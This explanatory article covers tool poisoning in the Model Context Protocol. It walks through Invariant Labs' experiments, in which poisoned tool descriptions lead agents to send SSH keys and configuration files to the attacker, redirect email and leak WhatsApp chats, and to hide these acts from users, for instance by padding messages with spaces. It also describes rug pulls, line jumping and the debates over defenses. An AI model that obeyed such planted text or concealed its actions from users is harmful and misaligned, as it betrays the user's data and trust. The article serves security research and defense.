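# Invariant Labs' disclosure of tool poisoning in the Model Context Protocol

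## The protocol and the first attack: an adding tool that leaks private files

Tool poisoning is an attack on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a file reader or an email sender. The attacker writes instructions into a tool's description, and the agent follows them as though its user had given them. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, researchers at the Swiss security company Invariant Labs, introduced the term in *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025. The post covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Its first demonstration used a tool that adds two numbers. When a user of the code editor Cursor asked for a sum, the agent also read the user's private files and sent them to the server that offered the tool. The post also described two variants. A rug pull changes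 a tool's description after the user has approved it, and shadowing uses one tool's description to redirect another server's tool.

### How a tool's description reaches the model

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), the company complained that every new data source needed its own custom connection to every AI application. With a shared standard, a developer can write the connection once.

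The protocol connects two programs, a client and a server. The client is the application the user runs, such as Cursor or Anthropic's Claude Desktop, and it contains the agent. (The specification calls this application the host and uses "client" for a component inside it, but many writers call the whole application the client.) The server offers tools to the client. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that MCP servers are usually programs that people install on their own computers, though remote servers also exist.

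The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs the tool accepts. The specification then in force, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), gives the example of a weather tool with a one-line description and a single input, the location. When the model selects a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and input values. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the client passes to the model.

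The model only reads text and has no direct contact with the server, so the client has to copy the descriptions of all connected tools into the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it acts. The Model Context Protocol project's overview of the standard leaves the handling of that context to each application, and applications tend to copy the descriptions whole. *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, observed that this happens as soon as a client connects to a server, before any tool has run. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) audited the code of twelve frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, and found that descriptions went to the model word for word. The protocol doesn't limit the length of the descriptions or restrict their content.

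Models have good reason to take tool descriptions seriously, because the descriptions exist to steer them. The July 2026 revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), even advises developers whose tools create something temporary, such as a shopping basket, to state in the description how long it will last, so that the model can consider this before creating one. An agent that ignored such text would be bad at using tools. An instruction to do something first, or to fill in an input a certain way, looks normal in a tool description but would look out of place in the middle of a news article.

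The underlying weakness is older than MCP. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named it indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, and the model then follows them. One of their targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever web page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in the page's HTML comments, which browsers don't display. In one session, they played a user asking about tomorrow's weather. The chatbot answered, then began asking personal questions. After the "user" gave a name, it offered a link through which an attacker could have collected that name. The planted instructions specified only the goal and the need for discretion; the chatbot came up with the small talk. The attack was less reliable in code-completion tools, where it was very sensitive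 to the surrounding text and much less effective inside larger programs.

Greshake and colleagues' explanation was that these applications blur the line between data and instructions. A model receives its user's request and a stranger's web page as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which part the model should obey. They also built test applications in which the model could search, read web pages and handle email. The researchers wrote the tool descriptions for these applications, and the attacker's text arrived later, in a page or a message. In MCP, whoever runs the server writes the tool descriptions, so an attacker who runs a server can put text directly into them.

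Invariant Labs presented tool poisoning as a specialized form of indirect prompt injection. It defined the attack as malicious instructions in MCP tool descriptions that are visible to models but not to users. Later writers also count instructions in a tool's other metadata, such as the notes that explain each input. The security company Wallarm has since described the contribution as an existing idea applied to a new attack surface, along with a name that others adopted, which seems about right.

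### Experiment 1

In the first experiment, the attacker's server offers a tool called `add`. Its schema lists two whole numbers and a text input called `sidenote`, which isn't needed to add them.

The tool's description begins with an accurate line about adding two numbers. The attacker then adds a passage, marked as important, that tells the model to read two files before using the tool and put their contents into the spare input, on the pretext that the tool will otherwise fail. One file is Cursor's own MCP configuration. The other is the user's private SSH key, which proves the user's identity when logging in to other computers. To conceal this, the attacker also tells the model to fill its visible answer with an explanation of how addition works and not to mention the files, on the grounds that doing so might upset the user.

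The attack then runs as follows:

1. The user connects Cursor to the server. Cursor asks for the list of tools and puts the poisoned description into the model's context.
2. The user asks for a sum.
3. The agent settles on `add` and treats the file-reading as a condition for using it. As a coding agent, it already has access to the user's files, and it opens both.
4. The agent prepares a call to `add` with the two numbers and, in the spare input, the contents of the files.
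5. Cursor asks the user to confirm the call, and the user agrees.
6. The server receives everything in the call and returns the correct sum.

No message in the attack breaks the rules of the protocol. The schema declares `sidenote` as text and the call supplies text, so a program that compared the two would find nothing wrong. In the version that Invariant Labs printed, the tool's code is one line that returns the sum and never uses `sidenote`. A reviewer who checked the code but skipped the description would notice at most an unused input.

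The attack needs no malicious code if the server runs on the attacker's machine, because the theft is complete as soon as the call arrives. If the server runs on the user's own computer, the call only moves the files from one local program to another, and something still has to send them out. The post leaves out this distinction, but Willison made it explicit in a simplified retelling, where one extra line of code forwards the stolen text to an outside address.

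A malicious local server usually runs with the user's own permissions, so it could read the SSH key itself without involving the model. Poisoning the description still helps such an attacker because it moves the suspicious part out of the code. But the technique adds the most for a remote server, which can't read the user's disk and needs an agent inside the user's editor to fetch the files.

The configuration file, `mcp.json`, is a less obvious target than the SSH key but may be worth more to an attacker. It lists the servers that Cursor connects to, often with their credentials. In its current documentation, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Cursor has users pass API keys and tokens (the passwords that programs use with one another) through this configuration, although it also lets them refer to a key stored elsewhere. Anyone who obtains a file that contains the keys can use the connected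 services as the user. Invariant Labs gave the example of Zapier, a service that automates work across many other applications, where one credential can give access to a whole set of workflows.

People do write keys into these files. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 were valid. Files that never left a laptop presumably hold working keys at a higher rate, since their owners are still using those keys.

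### Why the approval step failed

According to a copy of Cursor's older documentation on the website Glama, Cursor by default asked for permission before the agent used an MCP tool. Users could click an arrow next to the tool's name to see the inputs. They could also turn on a "Yolo mode" that ran tools without asking.

Invariant Labs found that Cursor's dialog showed a short summary with the tool's name, and that even the expanded view left out part of the input, including the SSH key. A user who had just asked for a sum therefore saw a request to run a tool called `add`, as they would expect. The specification had advised clients since its first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), to show users the inputs before each call to prevent data leaks.

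Cursor also did not display the full description, so the user could not learn what the extra input was for. It asked for approval only after the agent had opened the files, although refusing then would still have prevented the files from being sent.

If the dialog had shown the complete inputs, a user who expanded it would probably have noticed this attack, because a private key is a long, conspicuous block of characters. Invariant Labs pointed out, without testing it in the post, that an attacker can have the model encode the data first, so that even a full display shows only a string that means nothing to the reader. Cursor still asks for approval by default and still hides the inputs behind an arrow. It now also has a mode in which tools on an approved list run immediately and an automatic classifier screens the other calls.

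### How far the evidence goes

The post shows that the attack can work, but not how often it succeeds. The evidence consists of screenshots from Cursor, and Invariant Labs did not report the number of attempts, the attack success rate (the share of test runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction) or which model Cursor was running. Five days later, Invariant Labs released its code as *MCP Tool Poisoning Experiments* (2025), also with example runs in Cursor, so others could try the attack themselves.

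Invariant Labs opens the post by naming Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier as susceptible alongside Cursor. It argues that the attack should work on any client that does not properly check or display tool descriptions. That is a sensible inference from a shared design, but Invariant Labs reported no test on Anthropic, OpenAI or Zapier.

Both experiments in the post ran on Cursor alone, but Shaikh and Montaruli later wrote that Invariant demonstrated the attack in Claude Desktop and Cursor. The mistake may come from Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), which came out ten days after the disclosure and lists Claude Desktop among the susceptible products, also without a test.

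The evidence that Claude Desktop was vulnerable to a poisoned description that spring comes from another team, Trail of Bits. On 21 April 2025 it published a description that falsely claimed the user's operating system required a certain prefix before every command. The prefix was itself a command that let any account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home directory. The clients that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction. About a year later, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) covered seven clients, with a file-reading test similar to Invariant's. Cursor leaked the files through a hidden input, and Claude Desktop refused. The two results don't conflict, because the attack texts differed and the models very likely did too, but they make a bare list of "susceptible" companies look uninformative.

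Invariant Labs also had a commercial interest in the problem. It was a spin-off from the university ETH Zurich, founded in 2024 according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025), and its products included Guardrails, software that enforces rules on what an agent may do. In the disclosure, it recommended its own "Invariant stack" for keeping servers apart. On 11 April it released MCP-Scan, a free scanner for poisoned descriptions, and used the launch post to invite readers to sign up for Guardrails. By 24 April it had a deal to scan every server in an online directory, which it publicized in *Announcing our partnership with Smithery* (2025). Two months later the security company Snyk bought Invariant Labs for an undisclosed price, and in the announcement Snyk (2025) credited it with discovering and naming "tool poisoning".

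This casts little doubt on the experiment, since the code is public and Trail of Bits got a similar result with its own text. There is more reason to be careful with the post's long list of affected companies and its choice of remedies, which go beyond the experiment.

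## Tools that change after approval and tools that redirect other tools

In principle, a user could have stopped the attack in Experiment 1 by reading the whole description of `add` before approving it. That precaution is much less effective against rug pulls and shadowing, because a rug pull changes the tool after the user has approved it, and shadowing causes harm through a tool from a server the user has good reason to trust.

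### Rug pulls

Some clients ask the user to approve a server's tools at installation. That approval covers the text the server sent at the time, but the server sends a new list each time the client requests one, and nothing in the protocol requires it to match the approved list. Invariant Labs pointed out that a server can therefore be harmless until the user approves it, then send a description containing malicious instructions without changing the tool's name or inputs.

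Honest servers sometimes need to change their tools after approval, for instance to add one when the developer ships a new feature. The current Model Context Protocol specification allows the set of tools to change over time. It recommends that a server that has declared support for change notices send one when its list changes, but it requires neither the notice nor the declaration, so an attacker would just not send one. The specification also doesn't require the client to ask the user again after a change.

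How soon the new text reaches the model depends on the client. Shaikh and Montaruli found that all twelve frameworks in their audit fetched the tool list at most once per session, and that none compared a description with the previous version. According to a feature request on Cursor's forum, Cursor's command-line client ignores change notices and fetches the list again only when the user restarts the session. So a changed description will often take effect at the next launch. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that, under the July 2026 revision, clients may also store the list for as long as the server permits, which gives the server some control over when they fetch it again.

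Invariant Labs compared the rug pull to an attack on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public collection from which Python programmers install one another's code. Attackers upload a package there and later modify it to include harmful code. Both attacks abuse trust in the same way, but defenders of package indexes have more ways to detect them. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) observes that a malicious package leaves traces in dependencies and build files, and that developers can check a package against a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. MCP has no such integrity check for tool definitions, and a successful attack through a tool's description leaves no program file or build log to inspect.

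That contrast is greatest for remote servers, whose operators could restore the harmless description after the attack. A local server usually comes as a package, so the user could at least check the files. But even an unchanged program can send different descriptions at different times, as Invariant Labs later demonstrated with WhatsApp.

Some writers use "rug pull" more broadly. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) also applies the term to changes in a tool's code or in the address it contacts, and warns of gradual drift, where no single update is large enough to cause alarm. It also states that clients do not alert users when a definition changes, a complaint Invariant Labs had made a year earlier.

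An attacker can also delay the harm without changing the tool's description. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a description that has no effect until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The model then forwards the conversation so far to the attacker. A client that compared old and new descriptions would find no difference, but a person who read the description at the start could still catch the attack.

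### Shadowing: Experiment 2

In the second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one that again offered an adding tool. This time, the adding tool's description was mostly about email. The attacker claimed that the adding tool affected the email tool, so every message now had to go to one particular address, with the real recipient named in the body, supposedly to avoid a technical problem. The attacker also warned the model that using the recipient field normally would crash the application and lose data, and told it not to bother the user with any of this.

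The attack runs as follows:

1. Cursor fetches the lists of tools from both servers and puts all the descriptions into the model's context.
2. The user asks the agent to email a particular person.
3. The agent correctly chooses the trusted server's email tool, but enters the attacker's address as the recipient.
4. The trusted server receives a well-formed request and sends the email to the attacker.

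In Invariant Labs' test, the agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had explicitly named someone else. The description of the attacker's tool only had to be in the agent's context; the tool itself never had to run. In the session log, the changed recipient appeared only in the inputs to the email tool, and the agent didn't mention the change in its messages.

The developer of the email server could have done little about this. The request looks like any other, and as Krakauer and Schaad note, no server can detect which other servers share its context. Since the body names the real recipient, the attacker could forward the email to that person, and neither correspondent would have an obvious reason to suspect anything.

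Experiment 2 also requires less of the attacker's server than Experiment 1. Experiment 1 could steal the files only if the adding tool had a spare input and the agent called the tool. In Experiment 2, the server delivers one piece of text and receives nothing back, so running it in a sandbox without access to the user's files or the network wouldn't stop the attack.

Sources differ on what "shadowing" means. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows Invariant Labs' usage, but *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a tool whose name and description closely imitate those of a trusted tool. Clients can reduce confusion between such tools by adding a server identifier to each tool's name, as the specification advises when names collide. These identifiers don't help against the attack in Experiment 2, where the agent picks the right tool but passes it the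 wrong arguments.

Invariant Labs listed other uses for shadowing, such as secretly passing one server's credentials to another. These uses seem plausible, but the experiment tested only the redirected email.

### The two combined: WhatsApp

On 7 April, six days after the disclosure, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined a rug pull with shadowing. The attack targeted an agent with access to whatsapp-mcp, a server that lets an agent search contacts and read and send messages through a user's personal WhatsApp account. The user had also installed the attacker's server, which offered a "fact of the day".

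At the first launch, this tool had a harmless one-line description, and it did return a fact about an early computer virus. A user who read everything before approving it would have found nothing wrong. At the second launch, the same program sent a long description about WhatsApp. In it, the attacker claimed that all messages had to go through a relay at a particular phone number, and that the relay needed a copy of the user's recent chats to verify their identity. When the user next sent a message, the agent addressed it to that number and added the chats.

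Cursor asked for confirmation. Its dialog showed a phone number, which many people would not recognize as wrong because they rely on their contact list, and a message that looked like a short greeting. The attacker had told the model to put many spaces after the greeting, so the stolen chats were far off to the right. Cursor hid its horizontal scroll bars, and a user would have had to scroll sideways through what looked like empty space to find the chats.

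The agent sent the stolen messages from the user's own WhatsApp account, through the trusted server. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this, because the agent reads and sends messages as the user. Invariant Labs described the loss as the user's entire chat history "when in context". The planted text asked for the result of an earlier request to list chats, so the agent could leak only what it had already read.

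A malicious server can also limit the attack to a few hours or to certain users, which makes it hard to trace. The July 2026 specification forbids a server to vary its list of tools from one connection to the next, but an attacker is unlikely to comply. As in the first disclosure, Invariant Labs supported the demonstration with screenshots from Cursor and gave no success rate.

### Line jumping

On 21 April, Trail of Bits gave the problem a different name, "line jumping", because the model has already read the attacker's text by the time the client asks the user to approve a tool call. Trail of Bits deliberately used this in its own test with the invented operating system. The tool description listed everyday questions, such as how much disk space was left, for which the model was to add the dangerous prefix without calling the attacker's tool.

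Trail of Bits slightly overstated the problem when it argued that this defeats MCP's requirement of consent before any tool runs. In Experiment 2 and the WhatsApp attack, the harmful step was still a tool call, so a client that asks the user to approve every call would have asked about that one. But the user would have been approving a trusted tool doing the sort of thing they had just requested. Shaikh and Montaruli make a similar point about the Agno framework, saying that its confirmation step lets users check an action but doesn't tell them what prompted it.

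The user then has to notice a wrong address or a strange command. Trail of Bits doubts that people will manage this, since they tend to consult AI assistants about things they don't know well, and many coding tools let them turn confirmation off. It calls the result "human-as-the-rubber-stamp". Trail of Bits also suggested, without testing it, that a tool description could lead the model to write subtly insecure code or play down security warnings. This might not involve a tool call, in which case the client would have nothing to ask the user to confirm.

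Experiment 2 also undermined the separation between servers. According to the architecture page of the Model Context Protocol specification, servers should not read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the July revision kept this principle (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The attack did not literally violate it, because the attacker's server never contacted the email server or read the conversation. Instead, it supplied text that led the model to use the email server on its behalf.

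In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried to measure how much MCP adds to this danger. They gave agents the same tools through MCP servers and as functions built into the application, then ran the same attacks on both. Attacks that crossed from one server to another succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% without it. However, they used models from 2024 and planted the instructions in tool results and other material from servers, not in tool descriptions. The size of the gap is also puzzling, because an agent with built-in functions normally reads everything in one context too.

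When the researchers blocked all flow of information between servers, the success rate of these attacks fell to 8.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed also fell, from 94.2% to 61.8%. People connect several servers to one agent so that it can, for example, read a settings file with one and then query a database with another.

### What each attack depends on

The attacks draw on four features of the design, in different combinations.

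| Feature | Attacks that need it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats free text as instructions | All of them | Any agent with tools; MCP adds a field that the server's operator writes |
| All servers share one context | Shadowing, including the WhatsApp attack | The client, though the protocol encourages it |
| Descriptions can change after approval | Rug pulls, including the WhatsApp attack | The protocol permits it; the client fails to check |
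| The user sees less than the model does | Any attack that has to get past a watchful user | The client |

Willison argued in April 2025 that these vulnerabilities arise whenever a model has tools and reads text from people it shouldn't trust, so they are not inherent to MCP. Invariant Labs' own work supports this for the first feature. On 9 April, Invariant Labs added a version of the WhatsApp attack with no malicious server. The attacker only had to send the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. When the agent listed the user's chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts.

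This version took more effort because the original text failed, and the researchers had to begin the message with characters that imitated the end of a record in the chat list. They suspected that models are less likely to follow instructions in tool results than in tool descriptions, perhaps because developers train them to rank sources of instructions. If that is correct, MCP adds to the general problem by letting strangers write in the part of the context where models are more likely to follow instructions.

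Krakauer and Schaad classify tool poisoning as a protocol-level problem. In the case they studied, developers tried to tag untrusted content on the server side, but failed because the specification doesn't support such tags. However, their scheme includes only the server, a gateway that controls traffic between servers, and the protocol. It leaves out defenses in the client, so they attribute to the protocol anything that the server and gateway can't fix. Even with support in the specification, the tags would work only if the model treated the tagged content as untrusted.

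The client is more clearly responsible for the shared context, since it could load only one server's tools for a given task. But the project's design principles include making servers easy to combine, so a client that combines them is using the protocol as its designers intended.

Of the four features, changeable descriptions depend the most on MCP. When developers write tools into their own application, the descriptions change only when the developers edit them. With MCP, whoever runs the server controls the descriptions, and the protocol provides no fingerprint of the approved text, although a client could record one itself.

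The client determines what the user sees, since the specification prescribes no particular interface. The overview of the November 2025 version, Model Context Protocol (2025), states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves consent to application developers. A fuller display would give users a better chance of noticing a poisoned description, but it would not stop the model from following one, and it would not help users who have turned confirmation off, because they will not be looking at it.

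## Who should fix it: researchers, the protocol's maintainers, software makers and users

Invariant Labs called tool poisoning a "fundamental flaw" that needed fixing in the protocol, servers and clients. The protocol's maintainers have since assigned most of the work to clients, and some framework makers have assigned it to whoever connects a server. Willison traced the weakness to language models themselves.

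The protocol's maintainers are a separate party from Anthropic, which created MCP. In December 2025, Anthropic gave control of the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, according to IntuitionLabs. Anthropic still takes part in the project, as do Microsoft and OpenAI, but the project's statements from 2026 aren't Anthropic's reply to the disclosure.

### The case against the protocol

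Every client receives tool descriptions through a field that the protocol defines, so changing that field could affect all of them at once. The designers left it open-ended, and all twelve frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's audit passed on its text without checking it. The same behavior in all twelve suggests that the cause is the standard's design rather than individual developers' carelessness.

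Beurer-Kellner, who co-wrote the disclosure, published more ambitious ideas for the protocol the same day in a personal post, *mcp tool poisoning* (2025). He suggested that future protocols could define what a tool may do in a structured form and rely less on free text. He also floated "cross-origin policies" for MCP, modeled on the browser rules that stop one website from reading another's data. A browser can enforce such rules because it tracks which site each script came from, but a model reads all its servers' text together. Some program outside the model would have to keep the servers apart.

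Shaikh and Montaruli want the specification to require a label that separates descriptions meant for people from instructions meant to be carried out. They also want clients to pin descriptions by recording a fingerprint of each one and warning the user if it changes. Pinning would address rug pulls directly. The label looks much weaker, since the attacker's server would supply it and could label its instructions as descriptions meant for people.

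The US National Security Agency sided with the critics in May 2026. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (NSA, 2026), it wrote that MCP had a "flexible and underspecified design" and that the protocol's adoption had outpaced its security model. The agency argued that developers couldn't patch the risks at a single interface and would have to rework the whole lifecycle, starting with the protocol. Its main example of a poisoned description is Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack, so on this point it adds its authority but little new evidence.

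Invariant Labs' remedies focus less on the protocol than its diagnosis does. The company recommended showing users the full tool descriptions, pinning them, and controlling the flow of data between servers, all of which a client could do without any change to MCP. The most convincing criticism of the protocol is therefore that its specification permits these protections but doesn't require them.

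### The client as the guard

The maintainers' view follows from how they divided the work between servers and clients. One of their design principles is that servers should be extremely easy to build, which leaves the complicated jobs to the client. The architecture page of the March 2025 revision makes the client responsible for enforcing security policies, obtaining consent and combining context from different servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Only the client has access to all of the user's request, the tool descriptions and the outgoing calls. A message format can't control what a model does with the text it receives.

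The same revision introduced tool annotations, which are short machine-readable labels describing how a tool behaves. Model Context Protocol's official list of changes dates them to 26 March 2025, six days before the disclosure, so they were not a response to it. There are four yes-or-no labels:

- whether the tool only reads and changes nothing
- whether its changes can destroy something
- whether a client can safely repeat the same call
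- whether the tool deals with the outside world

A client might skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool from a trusted server, or show a warning before running a destructive one. If a server supplies no labels, the client should assume the riskier value for each.

In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol project recounted an objection raised when developers first proposed annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The post acknowledges that a server can still label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. Developers who need a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox.

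Even a truthful "read-only" label could have made Experiment 1 worse. The code in Invariant Labs' adding tool returned a sum and changed nothing, so the label would have been accurate. But a client that trusted the server and skipped confirmation for read-only tools would have removed the last check before the stolen files left the editor.

GitHub and OpenAI have co-written a draft proposal for further annotations about trust and sensitivity, based on gaps they found when running MCP in production. The Model Context Protocol post describes how one such label could work. After a tool that reads untrusted data has run, the client would treat the whole session as contaminated and require stricter approval from then on. An advantage of this defense is that it operates outside the model. But a poisoned description contaminates the context before any tool runs, so to catch it, a client would have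 to require stricter approval as soon as it connected to an untrusted server.

The maintainers took the same view of the client's role when Shaikh and Montaruli reported the rug pull as a flaw in the project's software development kit (SDK), the official code for building clients and servers. They rejected the report, saying that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They were right about the notification, but it is much less clear whether reviewing tool calls is an adequate substitute.

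### Whoever connects a server vouches for it

Framework makers have a reasonable argument for leaving developers to vet servers. They can't know which servers a developer has good reason to trust. A company that connects its own internal server wants the tool descriptions to reach the model intact, and a framework that blocked suspicious text would sometimes break legitimate tools. Developers already take responsibility for the packages they install and the outside services they use.

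Shaikh and Montaruli met versions of this argument when they filed five reports with four organizations, all of which rejected them.

| Software | Subject of the report | Reason for the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| MCP SDK | Rug pull | The client should review tool calls |
| LangChain, a widely used framework | Authenticity of data | The library should pass on exactly what the server supplies |
| LangChain | Validation of inputs | The software works as intended |
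| AutoGen, a Microsoft framework | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control a server, and the documentation treats servers as trusted |
| Haystack, a framework by the company deepset | Tool poisoning | Users should vet servers as they would any outside service |

LangChain was the bluntest, writing that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". deepset promised to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

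Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that no layer takes responsibility for agent security, but their five reports support a narrower conclusion. They classified only the Haystack report as tool poisoning, and the others concerned related problems. All five went to makers of libraries and none to the maker of a finished client such as Cursor or Claude Desktop, although the protocol's maintainers hold client makers responsible. The rejections do show that a developer who builds an agent from these libraries shouldn't expect them to check descriptions. In the maintainers' terms, that developer has built a client and taken on the duties that come with it, perhaps without realizing it.

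deepset's comparison with an outside service also leaves out an important difference. When a developer's program calls an ordinary web service, the program's own code determines what happens to the reply. An MCP server's description goes to an agent that may have access to the user's email and files. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, describes such text as functioning like executable instructions. Vetting a server therefore has to include its descriptions, and the vetting is only good until they change.

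### A weakness of any model with tools

Willison argues that the danger exists wherever a model has tools and reads untrusted text. If he is right, all these assignments of blame are incomplete. He describes the agent as a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate powers for the outsider's benefit. Models are prone to this because they treat any convincing text as trustworthy. Even a perfect MCP would not change that, as the version of the WhatsApp attack without a malicious server had shown.

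He also separated this problem from ordinary programming errors in MCP servers, such as passing unchecked text to the operating system's command line. Developers know how to fix those errors. He wrote in April 2025 that more than two and a half years of work on prompt injection had produced no convincing solution, and he headed the last part of his post "I don't know what to suggest".

He says clients should show users the original descriptions and alert them to any change. People who write servers should consider how much damage a malicious instruction could do with their tools, and users should watch for dangerous combinations. He later called the worst combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

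The maintainers have largely accepted this analysis. The Model Context Protocol post uses the trifecta to explain why annotations on single tools can't show how dangerous a session is. In its example, a malicious calendar event reaches an agent through a calendar server, and the agent also has a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The agent would be in danger whether the code tool came through MCP or was part of the client. According to the post, MCP makes it easy for people to assemble this combination from several servers. The maintainers thus concede part of the critics' case, since easy combination was one of the protocol's design goals.

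If the weakness lies in the model, the companies that train models should also be held responsible, though the other three positions hardly mention them. Shaikh and Montaruli measured very large differences between models, so the choice of model matters. But they also note that no provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection, and that any update could change how a model behaves.

### Did the protocol assume that descriptions were trustworthy?

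The MCP specification in force when Invariant Labs published its disclosure contradicts the lab's claim that the protocol's security model "assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy and benign". According to Glama's copy of the March 2025 revision, descriptions of a tool's behavior "should be considered untrusted, unless obtained from a trusted server". That sentence was less than a week old at the time, and it is missing from the same list of safety principles in Model Context Protocol's copy of the November 2024 revision.

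The Model Context Protocol's official *Specification* (November 2025) still includes the sentence, but the sentence is a weak safeguard because its "should" is in lower case. The specification makes words such as "must" and "should" binding only when they are in capitals. The binding rule, on the separate page about tools, requires clients to treat *annotations* as untrusted but doesn't mention the free-text description, where Invariant Labs put its instructions.

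It is also unclear what a client should do with an untrusted description. A client loses little by ignoring an untrusted annotation, but a model can hardly use a tool without some description of what it does. The exception for trusted servers may also cover almost every server. The maintainers write in the Model Context Protocol post that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. Those clients trust every server they connect to, so the warning never takes effect for them.

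Invariant Labs misdescribed the specification but was largely right about how clients behaved. Shaikh and Montaruli also make a mistake about the specification, citing the November 2024 revision as the current one in 2026. Their complaint that it has no mandatory rules for handling descriptions still holds for the free text.

### Does poisoning add anything if the server can already run code?

The best argument that the protocol's maintainers aren't responsible for the fix is in the project's security policy. According to the policy, when a client starts a server as a program on the user's computer, a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The SDK isn't designed to protect the two programs from each other. The maintainers don't count it as a vulnerability if one can merely crash or stall the other, unless an attacker can also reach the faulty code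 remotely or use it to escape a sandbox.

This reasoning is sound for an unrestricted local server, except that poisoning helps hide the theft from anyone who reviews the code.

Microsoft's objection that the attacker must already control a server is true of remote servers, but unlike someone who controls a local server, that attacker can reach the user's files only through the agent. Remote servers are not rare, since Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey that covered 7,973 of them.

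Poisoning also gives the attacker something new when the target is data held by other servers. Under the Model Context Protocol policy, anyone who runs a local server with reduced permissions is responsible for isolating it, but even perfect isolation wouldn't have stopped the shadowing in Experiment 2.

Beurer-Kellner pointed out that a useful tool can win many users before its owner carries out a rug pull, anticipating the objection that sensible people would never install a malicious tool. Microsoft and deepset rely on vetting tools at installation, when this one would still have been harmless. With a local server, the owner could equally put malicious code in an update, so again poisoning adds the most risk when the server is remote.

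### Can human approval carry the burden?

Since its first version, the Model Context Protocol specification has recommended that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The page about tools uses the formal term SHOULD, which lets developers depart from the recommendation if they have good reason. Willison urged them to treat it as a MUST. The overview says that clients must obtain explicit consent before running any tool, but that "must" is in lower case rather than the capitals used for formal requirements.

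Following that advice exactly would still leave the problem of line jumping, where the user reviews a call but not the text that prompted it. The overview in the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 text partly addresses this by saying that users should understand what each tool does before they authorize it. But understanding the email tool would not have helped the user in Experiment 2.

Relying on people to review tool calls is also a doubtful answer to rug pulls, because they may not do much reviewing. The maintainers' Model Context Protocol post reports that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, and that no client uses annotations to explain a request for approval. It also reports that GitHub offers a read-only mode for its server, which would remove many dangerous actions, and that about 17% of users turn it on.

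The NSA found a further gap. Some MCP software has no proper approval process at all, and where one exists, an approved server can often change what it does without anyone having to approve it again. The agency accordingly directs most of its advice at organizations, and much of it doesn't depend on an alert user:

- Keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data.
- Run each tool in a sandbox with as few permissions as possible.
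- Filter outgoing connections so that data can go only to approved addresses.
- Sign messages cryptographically, so that the recipient can detect tampering.
- Log every tool call with its exact inputs.

Separation fits the attacks best, because a poisoned weather tool can't redirect an email tool if the agent doesn't have one. The outgoing filter would stop a local server from forwarding stolen files to a strange address, but it would probably let through the WhatsApp attack, which sent the data through a service the user had approved. Signatures show who wrote a description and that nobody altered it on the way, so they help little if the attacker signed it. Shaikh and Montaruli report that OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks, has made tool poisoning the third entry in its list for MCP.

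The July 2026 revision of MCP left these duties nearly unchanged. Model Context Protocol lists the removal of sessions among the revision's major changes, and every request now stands on its own. A June draft on Model Context Protocol's official site kept the earlier wording on consent and untrusted descriptions. Its July page on tools still recommends human approval without requiring it, and the binding rule on distrust still covers only annotations.

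The new rule against varying the list of tools between connections might help defenders, although the maintainers present it as part of removing sessions. The list can still vary with users' permissions, and servers should return it in a consistent order. An honest server should therefore send identical descriptions to two users who have the same permissions and connect at the same time. If their clients compared fingerprints of those descriptions, a mismatch would be a reason for suspicion. The specification doesn't ask clients to do this, and the comparison would miss an attacker who changed the description for everyone at once.

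## What tests and real incidents show about the proposed remedies

Invariant Labs proposed three remedies: full descriptions, pinning, and limits on data flow between servers. Developers have since also built scanners that look for instructions in descriptions. If a user's client does none of this, the only remaining defense is a model that refuses to follow the planted text. Shaikh and Montaruli tested that defense on a large scale in July 2026, and their results are also relevant to scanning and to limits on what tools can do.

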